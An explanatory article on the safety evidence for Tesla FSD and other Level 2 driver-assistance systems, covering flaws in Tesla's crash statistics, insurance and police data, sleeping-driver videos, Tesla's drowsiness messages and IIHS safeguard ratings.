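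According to the letter, Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with American crashes that required a tow. Many tow-away crashes are milder. If airbags deployed in half of the tow-away crashes, for example, a fleet of average safety would appear twice as safe as the average. Tesla also compared its cars with all cars on American roads, most of which are older and have fewer safety features.

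Tesla also counts a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla's rule would exclude a crash in which a driver takes over from a car that is doing something dangerous and crashes six seconds later. In its review of Autopilot, NHTSA examined in detail 55 crashes in which the driver's steering had switched off lane centring, and up to 12 of them would not count under a five-second rule. Neither limit is right for every crash, though, because a 30-second window includes some that happen long after the driver has resumed full control.

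These objections show that Tesla's figures are unreliable, not that FSD is more dangerous than driving by hand. A better comparison would use the same drivers in the same cars on similar roads, with FSD on and off. Even that would measure the combined effect of the automation, the driver and the reminders, so it would not show whether different reminders would have prevented more crashes.

### What insurance claims show

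Insurers can study crashes differently because they know how many cars they cover and for how long. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims data from companies that insure about 85% of privately owned American vehicles. It studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and Minis. Some of the cars had partial automation.

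Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for rear-end crashes than those without, and HLDI found a similar reduction for the BMW and Mini cars. Adding partial automation brought no further benefit, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*. The 8% figure is for the warning and braking systems, although the article attributes the reduction to adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

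Claims don't record whether the automation was on, which makes any effect hard to detect. Suppose drivers use it for 10% of their miles and it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would otherwise happen on those miles. If crashes are spread evenly over all miles, the total falls by only 2%. A one-fifth increase would be just as hard to detect. HLDI's result is therefore good evidence that partial automation did not greatly change the overall safety of these cars, but weak evidence that it had no effect while in use.

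Jessica Cicchino of IIHS also analysed police reports on the same Nissans and BMWs from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The cars with partial automation seemed to crash less, but their headlights or the kind of people who bought them may explain the difference. It was about the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, as on fast ones. It was also largest in the dark, and some Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights.

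The cars were five to eleven years old when HLDI described the results, and HLDI acknowledged that newer systems might do better. The studies compared cars with and without partial automation, which does not isolate the effect of alerts. HLDI could isolate it by comparing claims for one model before and after its maker changed only the reminders.

### Sleeping drivers and new messages

The reminders seem to fail completely for some drivers. Shepardson (2026) reports in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* that NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. If even a few are genuine, drivers can fall asleep while the car keeps going.

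The videos can't show how often this happens, because they capture only what somebody filmed, out of an unknown number of hours of Tesla driving. A short clip also doesn't show how long the driver had been asleep or whether an alarm woke them a few seconds later. Some of the videos may be staged. When a similar one appeared in 2019, a Tesla spokesperson told CBS News that such videos "appear to be dangerous pranks or hoaxes" (*Disturbing video shows driver apparently asleep in moving Tesla on highway*), but that statement doesn't show that all of them are.

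Some drivers defeat the camera by wearing sunglasses or draping a folded banknote over it, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. A car could remove the benefit of covering the camera by refusing to start the automation, or demanding hands on the wheel, whenever the camera is blocked.

Tesla's software update 2025.32.3 reportedly introduced the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Another message suggested FSD to drivers who had drifted in their lane. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in September 2026, according to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). He distinguished between offering help to an alert driver who drifts once and offering it to a driver whom the car has classed as drowsy.

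Tesla's message has some merit, since a drowsy person steering by hand may leave the road within seconds, and FSD could keep the car in its lane. But FSD requires constant supervision, and tired people are bad at watching for rare events. The message also recommends a way to keep driving when the driver needs to stop. "You seem drowsy. Take a break" would be better advice, and the car could still help with the steering until the driver found somewhere to pull over. No published study appears to show whether Tesla's message has made drivers more or less likely to crash.

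In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version of FSD would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. Adapting reminders to traffic could reduce needless alerts, but it would rely on the car to determine when supervision is unnecessary, and the driver is there partly to catch the car's errors.

NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns drivers early enough to respond. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Electrek, Tesla has conceded that its software fix would have prevented only three of the nine.

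### Product ratings and real crashes

Product tests avoid the problem of missing mileage data because testers can simulate the same inattentive driver in every car. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of how well Level 2 systems guard against misuse and inattention. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

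Teammate, in the Lexus LS, was the system rated acceptable. When the tester looked away and held a foam block in both hands, it gave a visual and audible alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. One of Nissan's systems gave its first such alert after about 6 seconds and pulsed the brakes after about 21, just missing the 20-second limit. Seven systems gave no alert using two senses within the first 15 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres.

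Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for handling a driver who never responds. It slowed the car, called for help and could not be turned back on for the rest of the drive. An older Lexus system and two Genesis systems took no emergency action.

Both Tesla ratings were poor, but they do not show whether the recall worked, because IIHS tested software from before the recall. IIHS said that software updates might change its ratings, which apply only to the models it tested. A buyer therefore needs to check the software version as well as the system's name.

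A system can also do well in tests of attention reminders and still fail in traffic. Ford's BlueCruise met all the IIHS requirements for these reminders, although its overall rating was poor. IIHS published the ratings nine days after the second of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated. The IIHS tests do not cover the brief looks at the road that kept resetting the timer in the first crash.

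No published study appears to show that cars with better-rated safeguards crash less. IIHS gives credit for features that should help, such as early alerts through several senses, but it weights them by judgement. It also rated only one of 14 systems acceptable, which left little to compare.

IIHS gave different ratings to the two systems available on the Lexus LS and to the two available on the Nissan Ariya, so HLDI could start by comparing insurance claims for otherwise similar cars. The differences would still be hard to interpret, because the systems differ in more than their reminders and buyers choose which one they get. The Lexus LS also sells in small numbers. A manufacturer could run a much better test by sending each car one of two versions of its reminders at random and comparing crashes per mile with the automation on.
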